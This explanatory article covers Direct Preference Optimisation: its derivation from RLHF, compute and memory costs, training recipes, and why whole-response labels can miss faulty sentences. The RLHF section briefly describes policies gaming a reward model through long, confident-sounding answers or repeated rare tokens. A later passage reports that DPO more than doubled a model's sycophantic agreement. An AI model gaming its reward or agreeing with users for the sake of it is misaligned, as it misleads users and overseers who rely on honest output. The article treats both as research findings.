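# Direct Preference Optimisation: whole-response labels and segment-level supervision

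## Training a language model on comparisons between answers

Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO) trains a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, on pairs of answers in which a judge has marked one as better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as a simpler way to achieve the goal of an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Both methods use the same sort of data, in which each pair carries a single label for two complete answers, with no record of which sentence or step in the worse one was at fault. Researchers have since tried to supply DPO with finer labels, or to find the faulty parts without such labels. DPO takes most of its mathematics from RLHF, so this section covers RLHF first.

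### Tokens and log-probabilities

A language model produces a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model takes the prompt (the user's text) and all the tokens so far, and computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. The software draws one token from that distribution, appends it and runs the model again, until it draws a special end token. In reinforcement learning, a model viewed this way, as a probability distribution over responses, is called a *policy*.

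The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it. Suppose the prompt is "Where does the Danube end?" and the response is "The Black Sea", which is three tokens if we ignore the end token. If the model assigns "The" a probability of 0.5, then "Black" 0.4, then "Sea" 0.8, the response has a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.16.

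Such products shrink fast. Three hundred tokens at 0.5 each come to about one in 10<sup>90</sup>. So everyone works with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

$$\ln 0.5 + \ln 0.4 + \ln 0.8 = -0.69 - 0.92 - 0.22 = -1.83$$

The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. It is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more likely the response. Suppose training raises the probability of "Black" from 0.4 to 0.8 and leaves those of the other two tokens unchanged. The total rises from −1.83 to −1.14, which means the response has become twice as likely, but the total alone doesn't show which token changed.

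### From imitation to comparison

In pretraining, the long first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in web text. After this stage, it does little more than continue the text it is given. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?", which such a model may well follow with more questions about capitals.

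*Supervised fine-tuning* is the usual first remedy. Developers collect prompts and good responses, and a training program adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make those responses more likely. It does this by lowering a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the model is doing. Here the loss is the negative log-probability of the tokens in the good responses. The loss normally excludes the prompt's tokens, because the aim is to produce answers, not to predict what users will type. Every token of a response is a target, so the training signal at this stage is as fine-grained as it can be.

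Imitation is also expensive, because somebody has to write the good responses. In their survey for statisticians, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (which shares its title with Lambert's book), Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out that it is hard to specify one correct response for qualities such as tone, politeness or safety, and that people often find it much easier to compare two candidates than to write an ideal one. Lambert adds that imitation provides no examples of what to avoid, whereas every comparison includes one.

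Each training example is a *preference pair*, consisting of a prompt, a *chosen* response and a *rejected* response. Liu and colleagues take theirs from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the responses of many models. In one example, a user asked who the president of South Africa was. Flan-T5-XXL answered with just the name Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 said it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and advised the user to check a recent source because political positions change. The user preferred GPT-4's answer. Ramaphosa was the right name, but the answers also differ in length and in the caveat. The one-bit label records only which answer the user preferred, so it doesn't show which of these differences mattered.

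Annotators sometimes rate answers on a five-point scale or mark how strongly they prefer one. According to Lambert, the common practice is to discard the extra detail and keep only which answer was preferred. Meta used the strength of preferences in training Llama 2, but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing returns.

### Turning preferences into a score

To train on such pairs one needs a link between "people preferred A" and some quantity that a program can raise or lower. Nearly all of this work, DPO included, uses the *Bradley-Terry model*, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assigns each response a number, its *reward*, and makes the probability that A beats B depend only on the difference between the two rewards:

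$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The function σ is the *logistic function*, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If A's reward exceeds B's by 2, a judge should prefer A with probability $1/(1+e^{-2}) \approx 1/1.135$, or about 88% of the time. This probability is 50% when the rewards are equal, 73% when the difference is 1, and 98% when the difference is 4. The probability of preferring B never reaches zero, so the model allows for noisy judges.

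Rewards of 5 and 3 predict the same choices as rewards of 105 and 103. Comparisons can therefore determine only the differences between rewards, and a single reward has no meaning on its own. DPO depends on this property.

The basic Bradley-Terry model also simplifies by treating all annotators as if they shared one scale of quality. Liu and colleagues warn that ignoring differences in annotators' values, expertise or care can bias the estimated rewards.

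Nobody observes the rewards themselves. In RLHF a separate network, the *reward model*, estimates them. Developers usually build it from a language model by replacing the layer that outputs token probabilities with one that outputs a single number, which it computes from the network's internal state at the last token of the response. Training then shows this network the preference pairs and lowers the loss

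$$-\ln \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

Suppose the reward model scores the chosen response at 1.2 and the rejected one at −0.8. The difference is 2, which implies an 88% probability of the human's choice and a loss of 0.13. If the scores were swapped, the probability would fall to 12% and the loss would rise to 2.13, so the training program would change the parameters much more. Once trained, the reward model can score any response to any prompt, including responses that no human has seen.

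### Reinforcement learning with a leash

The last stage uses those scores to change the language model. OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern in 2022. According to Lambert, it was trained in three stages: supervised fine-tuning on roughly 10,000 examples, then reward modelling on 33,000 prompts, then reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts. For reward modelling, labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Leading developers in 2026 run many more stages, but DPO was introduced as an alternative to the three-stage version.

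The obvious goal would be to maximise the average reward. That goes wrong, because the reward model is only an estimate of what people like, and hard optimisation finds the places where the estimate is off. Lambert mentions policies that drift towards long, confident-sounding responses that score well without being more helpful, and others that repeat rare tokens which happen to push the score up. RLHF therefore keeps a frozen copy of the starting model, the *reference model*, and charges the policy for moving away from it:

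$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here *x* is a prompt, *y* is a response that the policy π produces, and 𝔼 stands for an average over many of them. KL is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. In practice one estimates it by sampling responses from the policy and subtracting each response's log-probability under the reference model from its log-probability under the policy. The Danube response has a log-probability of −1.14 under the policy and −1.83 under the reference model, so the difference is 0.69. The number β (beta) sets the size of the penalty for this difference, and β = 0.1 lowers this response's reward by 0.069. A larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point but leaves it less room to increase reward.

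Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety, since the policy might otherwise produce only a few high-scoring answers.

Ordinary training methods compute how a tiny change in each parameter would change the loss. That calculation doesn't work here because the reward depends on the parameters through a series of discrete token draws. Reinforcement learning instead produces responses, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The standard algorithm in RLHF has been *Proximal Policy Optimisation* (PPO), which runs four networks. *OPPO* (2025), a paper on speeding up the process, describes a single step, in which the *policy* generates responses to a batch of prompts, the *reward model* scores them, and the *reference model* supplies the log-probabilities for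 the penalty. The fourth network, the *value model*, estimates how much reward the policy can expect.

The value model is the only one of the four models designed to distinguish between parts of a response. The reward model gives one score at the end, while the value model predicts at every token how much reward is still to come, given the text so far. If the prediction is 2.0 before a token and 1.2 after it, then in the simplest version of the calculation, ignoring the penalty, that token gets an *advantage* of −0.8, and PPO makes it less likely in that context. If the prediction rises after a token, PPO makes that token more likely. PPO also "clips" each update, so that a token stops contributing to the change once its probability has moved past a set ratio in the desired direction. The policy then generates new responses and the cycle repeats, typically for hundreds of steps.

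PPO takes a lot of memory. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) estimates that it needs about 40 bytes per parameter of the language model, or about 280 gigabytes for a fairly small model of 7 billion parameters. This assumes that all four networks are the same size. The policy and the value model need 18 bytes per parameter each because they are being trained. The reward and reference models are frozen and need only 2 bytes per parameter each.

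It is also unclear how accurate the value model is. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers, calls it notoriously difficult to train an accurate one at the scale of language models. *Group Relative Policy Optimisation* (GRPO), a popular alternative to PPO, does not use a value model. It samples several responses to the same prompt, compares each one's reward with the group's average, and in its usual form applies the result equally to every token of the response. Zhang considers this a crude approximation that nonetheless works for shorter responses, which suggests that training can succeed without singling out the faulty part. The approximation gets worse as responses get longer, and they have become much longer. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, averages about 23,000 tokens on problems from a mathematics competition.

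### Which part earned the judgement

The value model's task is a form of *credit assignment*, which means working out which parts of a response caused it to be judged good or bad. The parts can be single tokens, but people rarely judge text at that scale. The natural unit is more often a *segment*, a stretch of a response that can be judged on its own, such as a phrase, a sentence, a step in a calculation or a turn in a dialogue.

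Zhang defines what a segment "earned" as the change in average reward when an alternative replaces it, with everything before it held fixed and the model finishing the response from there. The result depends on the alternative chosen and on how the model continues, so a sentence has no single true credit. A method that only predicts reward from the text, such as a value model, estimates a different quantity, and Zhang treats it as a proxy until someone has checked it against such replacements.

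Here is an invented answer to a request for a few facts about the Danube:

> The Danube rises in the Black Forest in Germany. It flows through four capital cities: Vienna, Bratislava, Budapest and Belgrade. It empties into the Adriatic Sea. It is the second-longest river in Europe, after the Volga.

Three of the sentences are true. The third is false, since the river ends in the Black Sea.

*Outcome supervision* means rating such an answer as a whole. The rating might be a mark out of ten, a verdict of right or wrong, or, in a preference pair, a *whole-response label* marking the answer as better or worse than another complete answer. *Process supervision* means rating each step. The Danube answer would get four *segment labels*, one per sentence, and only the third would be negative.

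Outcome and process reward models differ in the labels they are trained on. Lambert describes *outcome reward models* that make a prediction at every token but are trained with the same label on each one, based on the final answer. Their output can therefore look more fine-grained than their labels are, and a faulty step in a solution that ends correctly gets the same positive label as the sound steps around it. A *process reward model* learns from a separate label at the end of each step, commonly correct, neutral or incorrect. This label is based on whether the step itself is sound, which is not always the same as whether the solution is on its way to the right result.

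Math-Shepherd, one of the methods in Zhang's survey, labels steps without human annotators. It samples several continuations from each step of a mathematical solution and marks the step as correct if enough of them reach the right answer. This works because a program can check the final answer to a maths problem. Four sentences about a river have no final answer to check, so a person or another model has to judge each sentence.

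## How DPO works and what it saves

RLHF searches for the best policy by trial and error, using a reward model to score each attempt. Rafailov and colleagues instead start from a formula for the best policy under the same objective, including the KL penalty. They solve this formula for the reward and derive a loss that needs neither the reward model nor the trial and error. Both the savings and the weaknesses of DPO follow from this short derivation.

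### The best policy as a formula

Take a single prompt $x$, and suppose for the moment that every response $y$ has a known reward $r(x,y)$. Write $\pi(y|x)$ for the probability that the policy gives to $y$. The KL divergence is the average of $\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses drawn from the policy, so both parts of the RLHF objective are averages over the same responses and fit into one bracket:

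$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} \,\right]$$

Dividing by −β turns the search for a maximum into a search for a minimum. The reward then moves inside the logarithm:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\, \ln\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}} \,\right]$$

This is nearly another KL divergence, between the policy and the expression in the denominator. But the denominator is not a probability distribution, since the reference probabilities no longer add up to one after the multiplication by $e^{r/\beta}$. Dividing by their total fixes that. The total goes by a name from statistical physics, the *partition function*:

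$$Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The quantity to minimise is now the KL divergence between the policy and this rescaled distribution, minus $\ln Z(x)$. No choice of policy can change $Z(x)$, which depends only on the prompt, the reference model, the rewards and β. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore the rescaled distribution itself:

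$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

So one gets the best policy by taking the reference model's probabilities, multiplying each by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, and rescaling. Suppose a model could give only three answers to the question of where the Danube ends:

| Answer | Reward | Reference model | Best policy, β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
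|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Black Sea | 2 | 30% | 50% | 68% | 89% |
| I don't know | 1 | 20% | 20% | 17% | 8% |
| The Adriatic Sea | 0 | 50% | 30% | 15% | 3% |

β sets how much the rewards count against the reference model's habits. At β = 2 the wrong answer keeps 30% of the probability, and at β = 0.5 it has almost vanished. "I don't know" loses ground at low β even though its reward is positive, because only its standing relative to the other answers matters. An answer to which the reference model gives a probability of zero stays at zero, however high its reward.

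Researchers knew this formula before DPO, but it was hard to use because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10<sup>500</sup> possible 100-token responses.

### Solving for the reward

Rafailov and colleagues read the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the best policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

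In the example at β = 1, $\ln Z$ is 1.18. The probability of "The Black Sea" rose from 30% to 68%, a log-ratio of 0.82, and adding 1.18 recovers its reward of 2. The probability of "The Adriatic Sea" fell from 50% to 15%, a log-ratio of −1.18, and adding 1.18 recovers its reward of 0.

The term with $Z(x)$ is still there and still impossible to compute, but it is the same for every response to a given prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the term cancels. In the example, 0.82 − (−1.18) is 2, whatever $Z$ may be. With $y_+$ for the chosen response and $y_-$ for the rejected one, the probability of the preference becomes

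$$P(y_+ \text{ beats } y_-) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi^*(y_+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+|x)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi^*(y_-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_-|x)}\right)$$

Nobody knows the best policy $\pi^*$ in advance. But one can put the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in its place (θ stands for its parameters) and look for the parameters that make the recorded preferences most probable. That gives the DPO loss for one pair:

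$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+|x)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_-|x)}\right)$$

The DPO loss has the same form as the loss that trains a reward model, −ln σ of the difference between two scores. In DPO, each score is an *implicit reward*, β times the log of the ratio between the policy's and the reference model's probability of the response, rather than the output of a separate network. The paper's subtitle, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, refers to this substitution. The *margin* is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one.

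Before the first update, the policy and the reference model are identical. The implicit rewards and the margin are therefore zero, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69, even if the model strongly favours one of the two responses. Suppose training then doubles the probability of "The Black Sea" and halves that of "The Adriatic Sea". The log-ratios are now 0.69 and −0.69. At β = 0.1, the margin is 0.14 and the loss has only fallen to 0.63. At β = 1, the same change gives a margin of 1.39 and a loss of 0.22. The smaller β is, the further the model must move from the reference to reach a low loss. In a response of several hundred tokens, small shifts at each token add up to large log-ratios, so β = 0.1 is a common setting.

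Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the substitution does not restrict which preferences the model can learn. Reward functions that differ only by an amount depending on the prompt predict the same preferences and have the same best policy, and each family of such functions contains one that is exactly a log-ratio. The proof concerns the ideal solution, but with a limited number of pairs, PPO and DPO can produce different policies. This is because PPO applies the KL penalty to responses sampled from the current policy, while the DPO loss contains the ratio only for responses in the dataset.

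### What each update does

A training program lowers the loss by moving the parameters in the direction

$$\beta\; \sigma(-\text{margin})\; \Big[\, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y_+|x) - \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y_-|x) \,\Big]$$

The symbol $\nabla_\theta$ stands for the direction in parameter space that raises a quantity fastest. The bracket combines a push that makes the chosen response more likely with one that makes the rejected response less likely. The factor in front, σ(−margin), sets the strength of the combined push. It is 0.88 at a margin of −2, where the model ranks the pair the wrong way round, 0.5 at zero, 0.12 at 2 and 0.02 at 4. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore hardly change the model. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this factor could make the model's text degenerate.

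A recent training run shows the effect of this factor. *CantoneseLLM v2* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) adapted two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 8 and 30 billion parameters, to reason in Cantonese. After 100 of 724 DPO steps, the smaller model already ranked 98.5% of held-out pairs correctly. The other 624 steps added 0.7 percentage points, and many of them barely changed the parameters. These pairs were easy because in 88% of them only one response contained any reasoning, so the model could tell the two apart by format.

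Each pair of responses has a single strength factor. Since a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, this factor multiplies the downward push on every token of the rejected response, including those in its true sentences. A later section covers whether the update still concentrates on the faulty tokens.

### One bit per pair

The strength factor reflects how badly the model currently ranks a pair, not how bad the rejected response is. A rejected answer that names the wrong sea for the mouth of the Danube and one that only ends on a clumsy sentence both start with a margin of zero, a loss of 0.69 and a factor of 0.5. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that pairwise comparison "may hide intensity of preference". One of the key limitations listed in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) is that DPO does not account for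 how distinguishable two responses are.

The detail that DPO discards is often available when the preference pairs are made. Cheng and colleagues had another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, score each candidate response from 1 to 5 on five qualities. They combined three of these scores, the lengths of the reasoning and the answer, and a check on the language of the reasoning into a total for each response. They kept a pair only if its totals differed by at least 1.0. Of this information, the DPO loss used only the order of the two responses.

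The loss also treats each label as certain, because it keeps falling however large the margin grows. If a hundred annotators judged the same pair and seventy preferred the first response, their labels would pull the margin towards 0.85, where σ is 0.7. A single label pulls it towards infinity, though in practice the margin stops growing when the updates become tiny or training ends. This may partly explain why developers run DPO gently. Lambert recalls that it took the field some months to find the right data and settings, in particular "surprisingly low learning rates" (the learning rate is the size of each parameter change). Cheng and colleagues trained for one pass over the pairs, at a tenth of the learning rate they had used for supervised fine-tuning.

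### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO in 2023 on three tasks, with models of at most 6 billion parameters. In the most controlled task, GPT-2-large was trained to continue the opening of a film review with positive text. A sentiment classifier supplied both the preference labels and the true reward, so the researchers could plot reward against KL divergence for 22 training runs across several methods. DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at every level of divergence, and it also outperformed a version of PPO that used the classifier's true scores.

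The second task was summarising Reddit posts with GPT-J, a model of 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared each method's summaries with human-written ones, and preferred DPO's about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%. These figures are for the setting where both methods did best, with the model always picking the most likely token. When tokens were chosen more randomly, DPO's win rate fell much less than PPO's. On news articles, which neither model had seen in preference training, DPO won 36% of comparisons against the reference summaries and PPO won 26%.

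A four-point gap is small, given that a change in GPT-4's instructions can reverse which method wins. In direct comparisons between the two methods' summaries, GPT-4 preferred DPO's 54% of the time when the instructions also asked for conciseness, but only 47% of the time when they asked just for the better summary. Human judges preferred DPO's 58% of the time.

For dialogue, the researchers trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's collection of 170,000 conversations. Of the methods that needed little compute, only DPO produced answers that GPT-4 preferred to the chosen responses in the data. The experiment gives little evidence about PPO, because the one PPO-trained model they could obtain did no better than the untuned Pythia. As a stand-in for PPO, they drew 128 responses and kept the one that a reward model scored highest, and DPO roughly matched this method.

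These results showed that a much simpler method could compete with PPO on small models, but they did not settle which was better. According to Lambert, reinforcement learning did slightly better in several later comparisons on the same data, though the choice of starting model and data matters far more than the choice of algorithm.

### Two networks and no generation

DPO's simplicity also saves computation. In *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) count the operations that PPO, GRPO and DPO need. These can be measured in *forward passes*, in which a network reads a token and computes its output. Training also requires a *backward pass*, which computes how to change the parameters and takes about twice as much computation. Training a network on one token therefore takes about three units, while running a frozen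 network takes one. If all networks are the same size, the paper's formulas give the following totals.

| Method | Networks | Units per token, without generation | Generates text during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | policy, reference, reward, value | 9 | yes |
| GRPO | policy, reference, reward | 5 | yes |
| DPO | policy, reference | 4 | no |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes three units of compute per token. DPO therefore takes only a third more per token, although each example contains two responses. Besta and colleagues call it "SFT-like, but not free".

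The difference between GRPO and DPO looks small here, and it disappears if a simple program checks the answers instead of a reward model. But GRPO also has to generate responses during training, which takes time that the table doesn't capture. A model writes one token at a time, so a 4,000-token response takes 4,000 passes in sequence, however many processors are available. DPO works on finished responses, so it can process all their tokens in parallel. In the longer of Cheng and colleagues' two rounds of reinforcement learning, generation took 81% of the time per step for the 8-billion-parameter model and 87% for the larger one. Besta and colleagues add that scoring finished responses while the model is still writing others can hide part of this wait.

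DPO also needs less memory than PPO. For a model with 7 billion parameters, *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* gives figures of 140 gigabytes for DPO and 280 for PPO.

One can also remove the reference model from the training loop. Since the model and the dataset are both fixed, its log-probabilities never change, so a program can compute them once, store them and free the memory the model used. Lambert puts the reduction in peak memory at 50%, which fits a count of the two networks' weights alone. By the survey's accounting, which includes the extra data that training keeps for each parameter, the saving is only a tenth. Computing the log-probabilities in advance saves no computation if training makes a single pass over the data, since the reference model still has to process every example once.

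Even so, that last part of the memory can determine whether a run is possible. Cheng and colleagues kept both copies of their larger model loaded during DPO, and 16 GPUs (the processors used to train models) ran out of memory. They could do the run only because their university's cluster had 32 GPUs free on an unusually quiet day. The run used fewer than 15,000 pairs but took 115 GPU-hours, compared with 107 for supervised fine-tuning of the same model.

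### Measured costs, and what they omit

*Less Data, Better Alignment* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods of training a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, all on A100 GPUs. DPO took 2.0 GPU-hours on 10,000 pairs. REINFORCE++, a reinforcement-learning method without a value model, took 6.5 GPU-hours on 10,000 prompts, of which 2.5 were for scoring responses and 4.0 for training. Both runs updated only added parameters, about 2% of the model, so the ratio between the two times may differ when all parameters are trained.

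The 2.0 hours cover training alone. The pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset whose responses other researchers had already generated and scored. To train with their own method, Yao and colleagues generated 54,236 responses, scored them with four copies of an 8-billion-parameter model, and kept the few that passed a strict filter. Generation and scoring took 13.2 hours, and training took 0.6. At that rate, the 20,000 responses in 10,000 pairs would take about 4.9 hours to produce and score, which would bring DPO's total to 6.9 hours, slightly more than REINFORCE++. This is a rough estimate, since faster scoring would lower it and any filtering would raise it. REINFORCE++ also used a small reward model that somebody else had trained. Still, the estimate suggests that much of DPO's advantage in such comparisons comes from reusing data, and a team that needs new pairs for each model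 may lose that advantage.

CantoneseLLM v2 allows a comparison of DPO and reinforcement learning within one project. Its last stage was *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), in which a program checks each response, for instance by comparing a number with the known answer or running tests on code. This stage took 1,697 GPU-hours for the two models together, or 2,472 with three failed attempts. Cheng and colleagues contrast it with 327 hours for all the earlier stages combined, but their own breakdown adds up to 283 GPU-hours, 154 for supervised fine-tuning and 129 for DPO. It lists continued pre-training separately, as 302 hours on Google's TPU chips, which are not interchangeable with GPU-hours. The unexplained 44 hours equal the time taken by the first, short round of reinforcement learning, so Cheng and colleagues may have counted that round on both sides of the comparison.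 Comparing RLVR with DPO alone is cleaner, and RLVR's 1,697 GPU-hours are about 13 times DPO's 129.

This accounting also omits the work of producing the data. For each of the two models, the team generated four responses to each of 60,850 prompts and had Gemini judge all 243,400 responses. Selection left 12,204 pairs for the smaller model and 14,679 for the larger, so each pair required 17 to 20 responses.

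DPO and RLVR also improved different things. Supervised fine-tuning had damaged both models, lowering the smaller one's score on a Cantonese benchmark by 20.5 points. DPO recovered 10.2 of those points in 14 GPU-hours, and RLVR recovered another 3.6 in 441. On the larger model, DPO recovered 2.3 points in 115 GPU-hours and RLVR recovered 9.0 in 1,256. RLVR also made the models reason consistently in Cantonese. DPO needed very little compute to repair a broken format, which was the smaller model's main problem, but was much less effective at restoring the ability to solve problems.

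### Recipes that include a DPO stage

DPO spread quickly once developers had found workable settings. Lambert credits Zephyr-β (October 2023) with starting the trend. Llama 3 Instruct, Nemotron-4 340B, Tülu 2 and Tülu 3 later used DPO too. In newer open recipes, DPO usually comes after supervised fine-tuning and before reinforcement learning. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes this order for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which kept it for the next generation.

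Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, give two reasons for keeping DPO in a long-reasoning model. Training on contrasts between preferred and rejected responses improved the model beyond what supervised fine-tuning alone had achieved, and reinforcement learning brought larger gains after DPO than directly after supervised fine-tuning. For the version that answers without a reasoning trace, they also used preference pairs to encourage short answers. Post-training, including repeated trial runs, took about 9 of the 56 days needed for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, so at this scale DPO's savings apply to a modest part of the total.

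Lambert, who is also one of the Olmo 3 authors, describes Olmo 3 training pairs in which a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the chosen response and a 0.6-billion-parameter one wrote the rejected response. The idea, known as *delta learning*, is that a clear difference in quality matters more than which models wrote the responses. But strong and weak models differ in many ways at once, and the label doesn't distinguish between those differences. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examines the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, whose DPO data consisted of 125,000 such pairs, 125,000 pairs judged by GPT-4.1 or a similar model, and 10,000 pairs from longer conversations. The model's rate of sycophantic agreement, or agreeing with users for the sake of agreeing, more than doubled during the DPO stage and stayed high through reinforcement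 learning. Training on the delta-learning pairs alone raised it more than training on the judged pairs alone.

Cheng and colleagues used DPO for a narrower purpose: to restore the reasoning that their smaller model left out of 64.5% of its responses after supervised fine-tuning. This worked, but the model also became worse at answering in the requested format. The rule for selecting preference pairs required the chosen response to have the longer final answer, and nothing in the rule rewarded following instructions. On benchmark questions that asked for a single letter, the share of answers consisting only of that letter fell from 70% to 10% after DPO.

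*Limite 1B* (November 2026) places DPO even earlier. The one-billion-parameter model first learns to match a larger model's token probabilities, then goes through one pass of DPO on about 18,000 pairs, followed by further supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its version of DPO averages the log-ratio over the response's tokens, where standard DPO sums it, so its β of 5 is not directly comparable to the usual 0.1. For a 50-token response, the two settings are equivalent.

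### What a fixed dataset gives up

In PPO and GRPO, the policy keeps producing new responses and learning from their scores. If it develops a fault during training, the fault appears in its responses and can lower their reward. DPO lacks this check because its preference pairs stay the same while the model changes. Besta and colleagues point out that it cannot directly explore behaviour outside those pairs. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes preference optimisation as shifting weight among behaviours the model can already produce, with the risk that failures found only in the model's own output go uncorrected.

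How much this matters depends on where the responses come from. In Rafailov and colleagues' procedure, the reference model writes both responses of each pair, so the data at least match the model at the start of training. When they used a public dataset of another model's responses, they first fine-tuned the reference model on the chosen responses to narrow the gap. Lambert reports that around the time of Tülu 3, in late 2024, good practice was to include some responses from the model being trained. Delta learning later got good results from pairs that two other models wrote, which challenged that rule.

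Yao and colleagues' experiments weakly suggest that a model's own responses are better training data for DPO. On MT-Bench, which scores answers to 80 multi-turn questions from 1 to 10, their Mistral model scored 7.41 before DPO. Its score fell to 7.08 after DPO on the 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs, but only to 7.35 after DPO on 742 pairs of its own responses. The smaller set had also passed a much stricter filter, so the source of the responses may not explain the smaller drop.

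*Online DPO* avoids the limits of a fixed dataset by generating and labelling new pairs during training. This brings back the slow generation step that DPO had removed and requires a judge or reward model to supply the labels. Many teams instead accept the limits of a fixed dataset and leave exploration to a later reinforcement learning stage, as in Olmo 3.

DPO also gives up PPO's value model, which, however inaccurate, lets PPO push one sentence of a response down and the next one up.

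## Why a label on the whole response can leave a faulty segment unpenalised

DPO has no counterpart to PPO's value model, and some researchers argue that it therefore rewards certain errors and penalises correct statements. Li, He and colleagues (2024), in *2D-DPO*, gave this as a reason to score responses sentence by sentence. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, gave it as a reason to hide some sentences from the loss. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

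1. Responses mix good and bad segments, and this includes the chosen ones.
2. A preference label covers the whole response and doesn't say which segments earned it.
3. The DPO loss adds up the log-ratios of all tokens with equal weight.
4. So DPO pushes up a faulty segment in a chosen response and pushes down a sound segment in a rejected one.

The premises are largely true, and the conclusion follows for a single preference pair. But a model trains on thousands of pairs, and later pairs may reduce the probability of an error that one pair made more likely.

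### How often preferred answers contain errors

A chosen response only has to be better than the rejected one. In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024) randomly sampled 50 pairs of responses to mathematics questions from HH-RLHF, the collection of Anthropic conversations that Rafailov and colleagues used for their dialogue experiment. Three annotators checked the chosen answers, and over 40% were wrong. When one user asked for the square root of 9, the chosen response suggested 3.16 and the rejected response said 3. With a sample of 50, the error rate could easily be off by ten percentage points, and the models that wrote these answers in the early 2020s were weak at arithmetic.

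For newer models, the best measurements come from mathematics, where a label often depends only on the final answer. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected solutions to competition problems from two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and had mathematics graduate students check every step. Only 49.6% of the 117 solutions with a correct final answer had sound reasoning throughout, and none of the 13 correct answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems did.

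Solutions with correct final answers are much more likely to contain a wrong step when the problems are harder. *ProcessBench* (2024) found a wrong step in 3.5% of such solutions for the school-level word problems of GSM8K, 18.8% for the harder MATH set, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. Models have become far better at mathematics since then, so these shares are probably lower now. Correct answers with a wrong step are probably still common on problems at the edge of a model's ability, which are also the problems it can learn most from.

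Factual answers also mix correct and incorrect sentences. Gu and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 177 factual questions and had an automated checker judge each sentence. The average answer contained 2.6 correct sentences and 2.7 incorrect ones.

The premise that a bad response contains a faulty segment is weaker for ordinary conversation. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) fact-checked 50 conversations and found only 12 responses that made factual claims, nine of which contained at least one error. Most of the other conversations were about recommendations, feelings or opinions. If an answer is too cold or too long, it may have no faulty segment, and a label on the whole response may be the right kind.

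### How much a whole-response label says about errors

A label on a whole response can carry information about an error without giving its location. If judges notice errors, faulty answers will lose more often than they win. This pattern is visible across many pairs, even though no single label gives the reason for the judge's choice.

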